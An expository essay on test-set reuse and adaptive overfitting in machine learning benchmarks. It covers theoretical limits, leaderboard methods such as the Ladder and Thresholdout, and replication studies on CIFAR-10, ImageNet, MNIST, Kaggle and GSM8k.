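Only choices made using the test set count towards $B$. A model with a trillion parameters adds nothing to $B$ if its developers trained and selected it without using the benchmark. The number of tests doesn't matter by itself. Suppose a team tests 10,000 changes on 4,000 questions, learns only whether each one passed some threshold, and sees ten pass. There are about $2^{111}$ ways for at most ten changes out of 10,000 to pass, so the error is at most 10 points. If a second team tests only 200 changes, any number of which might pass, there are up to $2^{200}$ possible sets of results and the error could be up to 13 points. The second team ran one-fiftieth as many tests but may have learned more about the questions. If either team also looked at the exact scores, or read the questions its system got wrong, $B$ could be far larger.

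The bound is too loose to serve as an error bar for most real projects. For the imagined team with 500 questions and 200 versions, the bound would be 38 points even if the team used only one bit of information from each score, while its reuse gap was 4 points.

### Worst cases and ordinary work

The voting attack shows what feedback makes possible, but real developers don't submit random answers. They change their systems for a reason, and most answers stay the same from one version to the next. Studies that collected new questions for old benchmarks have found much less adaptive overfitting than $\sqrt{k/n}$ would allow.

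Still, parts of the attack resemble normal practice. Hardt and Recht compare it to ensembling, in which developers combine several models' predictions, often by majority vote. Something similar could happen when a team combines two systems. Suppose both score 70% on the 500-question benchmark, and exactly one of them is right on 42 of the questions. The team writes 100 arbitrary rules for choosing which system answers each question, tests them all, reverses the ones that lower the score, and combines the rules by majority vote. The combined system should get about 37 of those 42 questions right instead of 21, which would raise its score to about 73%. The team might well conclude that it had learned when to trust each system, but the combined system would still score 70% on new questions.

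The attack is also much weaker on questions with many possible answers. Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of tests needed for a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. They attacked ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and 50,000 test images, starting from the outputs of a model that was already about 75% accurate. The most effective strategy limited each image to the few categories that the model rated most likely, which made the problem more like a yes/no test. Even so, their best attack gained only about 3 points from 5,000 submissions. The simple vote would have gained about 10 points if each image had two equally likely answers. Feldman and colleagues suspect that a well-intentioned developer is unlikely to stumble on an attack this elaborate.

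### Can a better scoring method prevent it?

Instead of reporting exact scores, a benchmark's operator could add noise to them or calculate something more complicated from the test data. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves a limit on all such methods. A method holds $n$ data points from some population, and an analyst asks it for one population average after another, such as a system's true score. Each answer has to be correct to within a small fixed error. If the analyst chooses all the questions in advance, reporting the sample average is accurate for a number of questions that grows almost exponentially with $n$. But if the analyst can choose questions based on earlier answers, no method that runs in a reasonable time (polynomial in the size of the problem) can stay accurate for more than about $n^3$ questions.

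In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit to about $n^2$ tests. A known method that adds carefully chosen noise to the scores nearly reaches this limit, so little improvement is possible. For 4,000 data points, $n^2$ is 16 million, although the theorems leave out constant factors. Without added noise, exact scores can become unreliable after only about $n$ tests.

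In the proofs, the analyst reconstructs the hidden sample using a fingerprinting code, a tool that companies can use to trace pirated films. Each customer gets a copy with a different pattern of watermarks, so the pattern in a pirated copy shows who leaked it. In the proofs, the data points correspond to the customers, and each accurate answer reveals a little about which points are in the sample. Eventually the analyst knows almost the whole sample and can ask about a property on which it differs sharply from the population. A method might avoid this by working out how each question applies to points outside its sample, so the analyst encrypts the question separately for every possible data point, and the method can decrypt it only for the points it has.

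This step requires secure encryption, so both theorems assume that one-way functions exist. These are functions that a computer can calculate quickly but can't feasibly reverse. The data points must also have enough features that a sample can't cover most of the possibilities.

Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, objected that the analyst in these proofs has an unfair advantage. The analyst chooses the population and hides the encryption keys in it, whereas a real researcher has no more information about the population than the method has. They split the analyst into two parties, one that picks the population and one that asks the questions without knowing anything about that choice. The $n^2$ limit still held, but the proof needed a stronger assumption, that secure public-key encryption exists. (Such encryption lets anyone encrypt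 a message, but only the holder of a secret key can read it.) They also showed that any attack built like the known ones would need this assumption.

Recent discoveries make these assumptions worth checking. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the affected schemes, but it excludes the post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets those standards, had reviewed the results Anthropic reported and said on December 3 that it remained confident in the standards.

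The first two theorems assume only that some one-way function exists, and breaking particular schemes doesn't refute that assumption. A proof that P = NP would, because computers could then, at least in theory, quickly find any solution they can quickly check. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported on November 28 that the question was still open and that most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP. Private-key encryption, the kind used in these proofs, also looks secure. The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, reviewed an attack that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found on AES-128, a standard private-key cipher. The attack reaches 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and doesn't threaten the full version.

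The assumption used by Nissim and colleagues is more vulnerable to quantum computers. For the version of their theorem with small data points, they give the difficulty of factoring large numbers and of the Diffie–Hellman problem as examples of sufficient assumptions. Post-quantum schemes are designed to replace encryption based on these two problems. But any secure public-key scheme supports a version of the theorem with larger data points, so their result doesn't depend on either example.

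Steinke and Ullman also proved a version that requires no assumption, so it would hold even if P = NP. It applies when each data point has about $n^2$ yes/no features, and it rules out accurate methods even with unlimited computing power. Hardt and Ullman, who had proved a similar result for about $n^3$ features, give a real example of such data: genetic studies that have hundreds of patients and record millions of positions in each genome.

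All these limits apply to methods that must answer every question accurately. A leaderboard can work without meeting that requirement. Blum and Hardt's Ladder method avoids the limits because it only has to track the best score so far.

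## Can a leaderboard give feedback without being overfitted?

Blum and Hardt judge a leaderboard only by how closely it tracks the best version so far. They work with error rates, where lower is better. If $R_t$ is the error rate on display after submission $t$, and $e_i$ is the true error rate of version $i$, the leaderboard error over $k$ submissions is

$$\max_{t \le k}\, \left|\, \min_{i \le t} e_i - R_t \,\right|$$

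### The Ladder

Their method, the Ladder, has one setting, a step size $\eta$. For each submission, the leaderboard's operator does the following:

1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the test set.
2. If this is lower than the displayed error rate by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and display the result.
3. Otherwise, leave the old number on display.

With a step size of 0.01 and a displayed error rate of 0.30, five submissions in a row might go like this:

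| Error rate on the test set | Needed for an update | Displayed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.312 | below 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.295 | below 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.287 | below 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.284 | below 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 0.271 | below 0.28 | 0.27 |

The first two submissions get the same response, so the team can't tell which of them did better and can't exploit the difference.

The Ladder works because it can produce relatively few histories of feedback. The displayed error rate never rises, and from 0.30 it can only take the 31 values 0.30, 0.29 and so on down to 0. This allows about $2^{192}$ possible histories after 1,000 submissions, compared with about $2^{11{,}966}$ if the leaderboard gave exact scores on 4,000 questions. Each history leads to one next version, so by the counting bound for adaptive reuse, that version's score is off by at most about 13 points with the Ladder. With exact scores,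 the bound is above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Even after a million submissions, the Ladder has only about $2^{490}$ possible histories, and the bound is 21 points.

A smaller step size makes the display more precise but allows more updates. There can be at most about $1/\eta$ updates, and it takes roughly $\log k$ bits to record which submission caused each one. The feedback therefore amounts to about $(\log k)/\eta$ bits, which permits an error of order $\sqrt{\log k/(\eta n)}$ on $n$ questions. Rounding adds an error of up to $\eta$. The total is smallest when the two are about equal, which happens at $\eta^3 = \log k / n$, and so the leaderboard error is of order

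$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even if the contestants fix all their versions in advance. Suppose that one of $k$ versions is slightly better than the rest, which are all equally good. An accurate leaderboard would reveal the better version, because the displayed error rate would drop when it was submitted. But $n$ questions don't contain enough information to identify it if its advantage is too small. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, this formula gives about 4 points and the earlier one about 12, ignoring constants.

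An operator may not know what step size to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the step size automatically. A new submission has to beat the current best by one standard error of the difference between their scores, which the operator estimates from their results on each question. This resembles a significance test at roughly the 0.15 level, but Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because the test's assumptions fail when contestants adapt to earlier scores.

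They repeated their simulated majority-vote attack against this version. To give the attack a better chance, they had it combine only the lists that lowered the displayed error rate. Even so, the displayed error rate was off by no more than they would expect for the best of that many random lists. The attacker has very few lists to combine because each record makes the next one harder to set. Even without a required margin, only about 7 of 400 random lists would set a record on average.

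A leaderboard that withholds scores might also hide real progress. To check this, Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to replay 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. In the top ten of the final ranking, only the sixth and eighth entries swapped places. On the public leaderboard, three of the top ten entries moved by one or two places. These changes are well within the noise, since the top entry was significantly better than only two of the other nine. The competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it helps.

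Blum and Hardt also suggest that the Ladder may explain why overfitting is sometimes mild on ordinary leaderboards. Developers who use a test set only to check whether their latest version scores well above the previous best "effectively simulate our algorithm", even if the leaderboard displays every score.

### Ways around the Ladder

The guarantee assumes that each contestant has one account. The Ladder always displays an account's first score, so someone who opens a new account for every submission gets about as much feedback as on an ordinary leaderboard. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) proved that with $M$ accounts the error is at most of order $(M \log k/n)^{1/3}$. This bound grows much faster with the number of accounts than with the number of submissions, $k$, which enters only through its logarithm. On a test set of 1,000 random labels, an attacker with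 1,000 accounts could raise a score from 50% to about 80%. As a defence, Blum and Hardt had suggested running one Ladder for each rank instead of one for each team, so that a submission has to clearly beat the entry that holds a rank, whoever sent it.

Showing only exact ranks instead of scores doesn't work either. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts, A and B. A submits a random list of answers, and B submits the same list with one answer changed. One of them will rank higher, say B. The attacker then changes another answer in B's list and submits the result from A. If the change was correct, A overtakes B. Otherwise, the attacker tries a different answer. The accounts keep overtaking each other until every answer is right. To prevent this, a leaderboard has to show nearly equal entries as tied.

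The version that sets its own step size has a similar weakness. Zheng's attack starts with a list of half 1s and half 0s and swaps a 1 with a 0 in each submission, which changes two answers. With so few changes, the standard error of the difference between the two lists' scores is very small, and so is the required margin. On 1,000 questions, correcting two answers raises the score by 0.2 points, while the margin is only 0.14 points. The attacker can therefore gain two correct answers at a time. Correcting a single answer would not be enough, because the gain would exactly equal the margin.

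A fixed step size blocks these small steps, but guaranteeing useful precision then requires a very large test set. Zheng calculated that an error of 0.1 requires about 1,000 labels and an error of 0.01 about a million. Even with a million labels, the ranking of two contestants is reliable only if their scores differ by more than 0.02. These are worst-case figures, and Zheng found that smaller test sets could withstand simple trial-and-error attacks because those attacks made poor use of the feedback. Zheng also showed that the separate margin is unnecessary because rounding already hides small differences, so a leaderboard can display each contestant's best score to the nearest 0.01.

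### The reusable holdout

Developers often want to know how every version did, including those that didn't set a record. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a method for this called Thresholdout. The developer has full access to a training set but can't see a second set, the holdout, which plays the role of the test set. For each version the developer asks about, the method compares its scores on the two sets:

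1. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, return the training score.
2. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with random noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The method also adds noise to the threshold. If a version scores 72% on the training set and 70% on the holdout, the developer normally gets back 72% and learns only that the two scores are close. If it scores 80% on the training set and 70% on the holdout, the developer gets back a score near 70%.

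The amount of noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without revealing anyone's data. A procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing any single data point changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, replacing one holdout question barely changes how likely the developer is to get any given set of answers. The developer's next version therefore can't depend much on the particular questions in the holdout, and it should do about as well on new ones. Privacy weakens as the answers accumulate, but as Google Research explains, it does so at a known rate even when each query depends on earlier answers.

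A holdout's protection against overfitting weakens mainly when an answer reveals a holdout score. With a holdout of n examples, Thresholdout can therefore check a number of versions exponential in n, as long as fewer than roughly n² of them overfit the training set.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated Thresholdout on 20,000 data points, split evenly into a training set and a holdout. Each point had 10,000 random features and a random yes/no label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst picked features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. With an ordinary holdout, the resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets. When the analyst could consult the holdout only through Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted the holdout, and the reported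 accuracy was within about 4 points (the threshold) of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the features were weakly correlated with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout. The threshold and noise in these experiments were lower than the proofs require, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

Thresholdout is awkward for large neural networks because they can fit their training data almost perfectly. Their training and holdout scores would be far apart nearly every time, and the budget would soon run out. But the training score only serves as a first guess, and the theorem holds for any source of guesses, so a developer could instead use scores on a private set of similar questions. For public leaderboards, which only need to track the best entry, Google Research recommends the Ladder because it is more accurate.

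### The shaky ladder

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds noise to the Ladder as well, both to the comparison with the previous best and to the displayed score. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this lowers the guaranteed error from order $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$, so the test set needed for an error of 0.01 shrinks from about a million questions to about 100,000.

Hardt also found an attack that explains why the original Ladder can't do as well. The ordinary majority vote attack fails against the Ladder because random lists soon stop setting records. But an attacker who knows the answers to some easy questions can get most of them wrong on purpose at first, then correct a few more in each submission. Every submission then sets a record, however its random answers to the hard questions turn out, so the Ladder displays its score. The attacker subtracts the easy questions'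 share of the score and learns how well the random answers did.

The attacker can do this only about $1/\eta$ times before no further improvement is possible. Combining that many lists by majority vote gives a bias of about $\sqrt{1/(\eta n)}$, which equals the step size $\eta$ when $\eta = n^{-1/3}$. Hardt proved that no method that displays nearly exact test scores can guarantee a smaller error than this.

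In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$ mostly neutralised the majority vote. On 4,000 questions that is 4.7 points, while the top entries on a leaderboard may be less than a point apart. Hardt conjectured that an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ is possible. But any improvement on $n^{-0.4}$ would also improve the best known methods for answering adaptive questions in general, where progress had stalled. In 2026 Allouah and Duchi still listed the gap as open.

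### Many ways to be best

The Ladder and its shaky version assume that a benchmark has a single score. Many language-model benchmarks cover several tasks, and users who care about different tasks will disagree about which model is best. In a September 2026 paper, Allouah and Duchi asked what happens when a leaderboard must track the best model for every way of weighting the tasks.

Their two-dimensional example has three systems, submitted in this order:

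| System | Error on task 1 | Error on task 2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

On a leaderboard that ranks by average error, the second system sets a record and the third does not, so a Ladder would not display the third system's result. But for a user who cares only about task 2, the third system is the best so far by 0.3, and a leaderboard that also serves that user has to display its result. All three systems have now been the best so far for some user, by at least 0.1.

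Allouah and Duchi call the greatest possible length of such a sequence the frontier capacity. More precisely, let $b_t$ be the list of system $t$'s errors on each criterion. The frontier capacity at margin $\gamma$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every new system has some permitted weighting $w_t$ with

$$w_t \cdot (b_s - b_t) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for all earlier systems } s$$

With one score and a margin of 0.1, the capacity is 11, because an error rate can fall from 1 to 0 in only ten steps of 0.1. With ten tasks and users who each look at a single task, the capacity is 101. If users can mix the tasks in any proportions, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of tasks.

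The test set has to grow roughly with the square root of the frontier capacity, until it reaches the size needed for answering every submission. For a fixed level of accuracy and confidence, the number of questions needed for $k$ submissions on $d$ criteria is

$$n = \begin{cases} \text{order } \log k & \text{if } d \text{ is fixed} \\ \text{order } \sqrt{k} & \text{if } d \text{ is at least a constant times } \log k \end{cases}$$

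For a million submissions, $\log k$ is about 14 and $\sqrt{k}$ is 1,000. The theorem doesn't determine the constants, so an operator can't use it to decide whether ten tasks are too many.

The $\sqrt{k}$ dependence arises because a leaderboard that only tracks records can still reveal every submission's score. An attacker can prepare a sequence in which every system is the best under some weighting, and build into each one a small error that depends on the quantity the attacker wants to measure. The leaderboard then has to display a new best value every time, and the attacker can work out that quantity from it. This is the general problem of answering every adaptive question, so Steinke and Ullman's limit of about $n^2$ tests applies.

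Displaying only the name of the best system doesn't remove the problem. The attacker can submit a system with an unknown score alongside one with a known score and see which wins. Repeating this with different known scores narrows down the unknown one.

Allouah and Duchi extended the Ladder to several criteria, which users can weight differently. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a new system's results if they improve on the retained ones by a clear margin under at least one permitted weighting. If it compared each new system with the previous best only under the weighting a user had just requested, it could discard results that later users need. Suppose the leaderboard holds a system with errors (0, 1), and one with errors (1, 0) arrives while a user is asking about task 1. The leaderboard would discard the new system because it is much worse on that task, and the next user, who asks about task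 2, would miss the best system. The Frontier Ladder also adds noise to its comparison and to the results it keeps, as the shaky ladder does. The frontier capacity limits how many results it can keep, and so how much it reveals. When the capacity is very large, Allouah and Duchi recommend ignoring it and adding noise to each requested best score instead, which requires a test set of order $\sqrt{k}$.

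### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

To see whether this matters for real test sets, Allouah and Duchi attacked four benchmarks using published question-by-question results. They used some of the questions to choose two strong models with complementary mistakes, then randomly split the rest into a reused test set and a held-out set 250 times.

The attacker submits thousands of routers, which are rules that send each question to one of the two models. The rules are random, so they don't depend on which model suits which question. The attacker then submits a final router that follows the majority vote of the rules that seemed to do well. This is the majority-vote attack again, with a choice between two models' answers in place of a coin flip.

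Under single-score feedback, the leaderboard displays a router's average error only if it beats every earlier submission, including the real models. Under Pareto feedback, it displays a router's results on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. During the attack, the difference between the displayed best score and the best score on the held-out questions varies, and the table gives its largest value as the score gap. One trial in ten had a larger gap than the one shown.

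| Benchmark | Tasks or categories | Reused questions | False winners, single score | False winners, Pareto | Gap, single score | Gap, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 56.0% | 93.2% | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 76.0% | 88.4% | 7.2 points | 10.5 points |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 61.2% | 100% | 3.5 points | 11.9 points |
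| Average | | | 48.5% | 95.2% | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks.

The reason the extra feedback helps the attacker is clearest on HELM Lite. A random router almost never beat the best real model on average error, so under single-score feedback the attacker usually saw no router results. With the extra feedback, the leaderboard displayed results for about 13,000 routers per trial, because a router could easily avoid being worse than any single rival on all ten tasks. The high rate of false winners on LiveBench under single-score feedback is probably due in part to its small test set.

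Requiring a clear margin of improvement, as the Ladder does, reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. With a margin of 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 66.8% under Pareto feedback and 8.4% under single-score feedback. Very large margins made the displayed scores less accurate again, because real improvements began to go unreported.

These results weaken Blum and Hardt's explanation for why reused leaderboards often stay reliable, since developers who respond only to clear improvements can still learn a lot from a benchmark with many criteria. But the attacks were deliberate. Ordinary teams don't submit 32,768 random routers, and Allouah and Duchi picked pairs of models that suited the attack. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the attack also had only seven real models to beat. However, many real leaderboards publish every submission's result on every task,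 which is more feedback than the attacker got. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided each new model and test whether the gains persist on new questions.

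## Did years of reuse spoil well-known benchmarks?

In the worst case, a few thousand adaptive tests can ruin a test set of a few thousand questions. By 2018, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for almost ten years, and often tuned hyperparameters directly on them. To measure the effect of this reuse, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected about 2,000 new images and tested 30 models on them in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they added 10,000 new images for ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 categories.

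### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images filed under about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and drew new images from the same keywords in the same proportions. Matching the keywords mattered because the most common one in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One researcher picked images using the original instruction sheet, and a second checked them. The team removed near-copies of existing CIFAR-10 images and ran no classifier until the set was finished.

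For ImageNet, the team took candidate pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that belonged to a given category. The share of workers who select a picture, called its selection frequency, is a good guide to how easily a model will classify it, so the team chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones.

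Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Expected if only difficulty changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | (sets the shift) |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
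| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 24.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | (sets the shift) |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 63.1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 73.7 |

### What the slope reveals

A drop like this can have three causes. Adaptive overfitting may have inflated the old score, the new images may be harder, or the new sample may be unlucky. Chance matters little here, because a score on 10,000 images is accurate to about 1 point. A single model's scores are not enough to separate the other two causes.

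Recht and colleagues separated them by comparing models from across a decade. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so adaptive overfitting should have inflated their scores the most. Part of each gain on the old images would then be missing on the new ones, and a plot of new accuracy against old accuracy would have a slope below 1. The fitted lines were

$$\text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7 \quad \text{(CIFAR-10)}, \qquad \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2 \quad \text{(ImageNet)}$$

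Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old images came with more than a point on the new ones. Consistent with this, choosing hyperparameters afresh on CIFAR-10 recovered only about 0.6 points of the lost accuracy. It should have recovered much of the loss if developers had fitted their hyperparameters to the old images.

A slope above 1 looks odd at first, but harder images are enough to produce it. A model that is already at 97% has few mistakes left to fix on an easy test, so a large gain in skill shows up as a small gain in score, and on a harder test the same gain in skill is worth more points. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of this, in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer follows the normal curve $\Phi$. In the simplest case, switching to harder images subtracts a constant $c$ from every classifier's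 position on that curve:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = \Phi^{-1}(\text{old}) - c$$

The last column of the table applies this formula, with $c$ set by one early neural network on each benchmark. On CIFAR-10, a single shift in difficulty predicts every other model's score to within half a point, leaving almost no gap that adaptive overfitting could explain. On ImageNet, the three later networks score 1.0 to 1.5 points below the prediction. This gap could come from a small amount of adaptive overfitting since AlexNet, or from the new images varying more in difficulty than the old ones, which a fuller version of the model behind the formula allows for.

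If reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the slope would be unaffected, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. Detecting that kind of overfitting requires new test data that really is drawn in the same way as the old.

### An accident in the replication

The new ImageNet images were harder than the team intended. Recht and colleagues had noticed that scores were sensitive to the choice of images. When they picked the ten candidates in each category with the highest selection frequencies, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set, instead of 11.8 points lower. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found that the matching procedure had favoured hard images, as they reported in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*.

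The selection frequencies were noisy because only about ten workers judged each picture. If seven out of ten select a picture from ImageNet, which has already been screened for clear images, it is probably a clear picture whose frequency came out low by chance. An unscreened picture from Flickr with the same frequency is more likely to be an unclear one whose frequency came out high by chance. Matching pictures from the two sources by selection frequency therefore pairs clear pictures with less clear ones. The same selection bias inflates a benchmark winner's score, but here it affected the choice of test pictures.

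Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to new workers, 40 per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the original study had found 71% and 73%. Reweighting the new images to match the old ones on these better frequency estimates cut the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical correction for the noise that remains even with 40 workers per image reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

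Engstrom and colleagues couldn't separate adaptive overfitting from other differences between the two sets, so it could account for some, all or none of these 3.6 points. They expect some of the remainder to come from biases they didn't model, such as some workers selecting more generously than others.

The correction also weakens the argument from the slope by lowering it from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09). At a slope of 1, gains carry over in full. But at 0.92, the bottom of the range, about 2 of the 26 points that separate AlexNet from PNASNet would not carry over to new images. ImageNet may therefore have a reuse gap of a few points, which seemed less likely under the original result.

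### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1994, comes closer to an ideal experiment. Hardt and Recht note that it has more than 30,000 citations. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them in *Cold Case*. They worked from two paragraphs in an old paper and some surviving code, and adjusted their image processing until its output matched the known training digits almost pixel for pixel. A neural network had nearly the same error rate on the official test digits (0.82%) as on reconstructions of them (0.81%), so the reconstruction barely affects the results.

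Nobody had ever tuned a model on the 50,000 lost digits. Error rates on them were slightly higher:

| Model | Official 10,000 | Lost 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model tested (an ensemble) | 0.24% | 0.32% |

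The differences are at most 0.41 points, although for VGG-11 that means 43% more errors. Adaptive overfitting may not be the only cause. The k-nearest neighbours method, which classifies a digit by the most similar training digits, has almost nothing to tune, yet its error rate rose by 0.24 points. The official 10,000 digits may be a little easier by chance, which would lower every model's error rate on them.

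Only two neighbours in the table, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, change places, and they were 0.04 points apart. Yadav and Bottou explain why reuse affects rankings less than scores. Suppose that one classifier gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong. Many of their mistakes are the same, and only the first is wrong on 40 digits and only the second on 10. Only these 50 digits matter for the comparison, and a split of 40 to 10 is very unlikely to be luck. Even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons, we could still conclude with 95% confidence that the first classifier is worse. The absolute scores are much less robust to reuse. After only 50 tests, the error bar on the first classifier's 2% error rate is half a point either way, which includes the second classifier's 1.7%.

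These calculations assume a list of comparisons fixed in advance, so they don't cover adaptive reuse. But the replications support the same conclusion, since ImageNet accuracies fell by about 12 points while the order of the models stayed almost the same. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote several of the studies on test-set reuse, has argued that benchmarks in general are better for ranking models than for giving absolute scores. A researcher can still use an old test set to learn which of two architectures is better, but a hospital that needs to know how often a classifier will be wrong should collect new data.

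### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Image classification might be a special case, and two of the three replications had to imitate an old procedure. Roelofs and colleagues avoided both problems by studying 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, where the public and private test sets normally come from the same data. For the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, they could also calculate how large a gap between public and private scores to expect from chance.

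The first analysis used all the submissions in each competition. With serious overfitting, public scores would keep rising while private scores levelled off. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the two rose together almost one for one. The average difference between public and private accuracy was usually within 2 percentage points, and it was negative about as often as positive, as expected from chance.

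An average over all submissions can hide overfitting at the top, because it includes early attempts made with little feedback. Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores. Two of the four largest competitions showed no sign of a gap between public and private scores even in this group. In a contest to predict customers' insurance purchases, the best entries scored about 1 point higher on the public set than on the private one. That contest had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test cases. On yes/no questions, an attacker with the same number of submissions could have used the majority vote to gain about 20 points.

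The fourth was a speech recognition contest that scored 24,263 submissions on a public set of only 3,171 recordings. The best entries did slightly better on the private set than on the public one. A single attacker with that many tries could have worked out nearly every answer to a test of 3,171 yes/no questions, but these submissions came from many competing teams, each of which learned mainly from its own scores.

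Five competitions had large gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues don't regard any of them as a case of adaptive overfitting:

- In a contest to identify the surface under a robot, the split between public and private data was not random.
- A contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from only seven people.
- One contest had a public test set of just 90 examples.
- Two had private test sets of 100 and 209 examples, so the private scores were very noisy.

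The small test sets in this list are still a concern because, as Roelofs and colleagues point out, tiny test sets are also easier to overfit. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, but many language-model benchmarks have a few hundred questions.

Their most sensitive check did find signs of overfitting. They calculated how often chance alone would produce each submission's gap, and most of the four large competitions had more unlikely gaps than chance would explain. The excess was smallest for each team's first submission, larger for all submissions together, and largest for the top 10%. Some of the excess in the top 10% is selection bias, because those entries were selected for their high public scores. But the difference between first submissions and all submissions is what adaptive overfitting would produce. The gaps were tiny, but test sets this large make even tiny gaps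 statistically detectable.

Kaggle contestants also have a reason to be careful that benchmark users often lack. They know that chasing the public score hurts their chances of winning, because the private test set decides the prize. A company that reports its result on a public benchmark never has to be scored on a second test set.

### Language models and contamination

*A Careful Examination* took the same question to language models in 2024. More fully, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares scores on GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems, with scores on GSM1k, a newly written set of the same kind. Every model received the same standard prompt on both sets. These are some of the largest drops:

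| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 8B (base model) | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9 | 47.6 | 4.3 |

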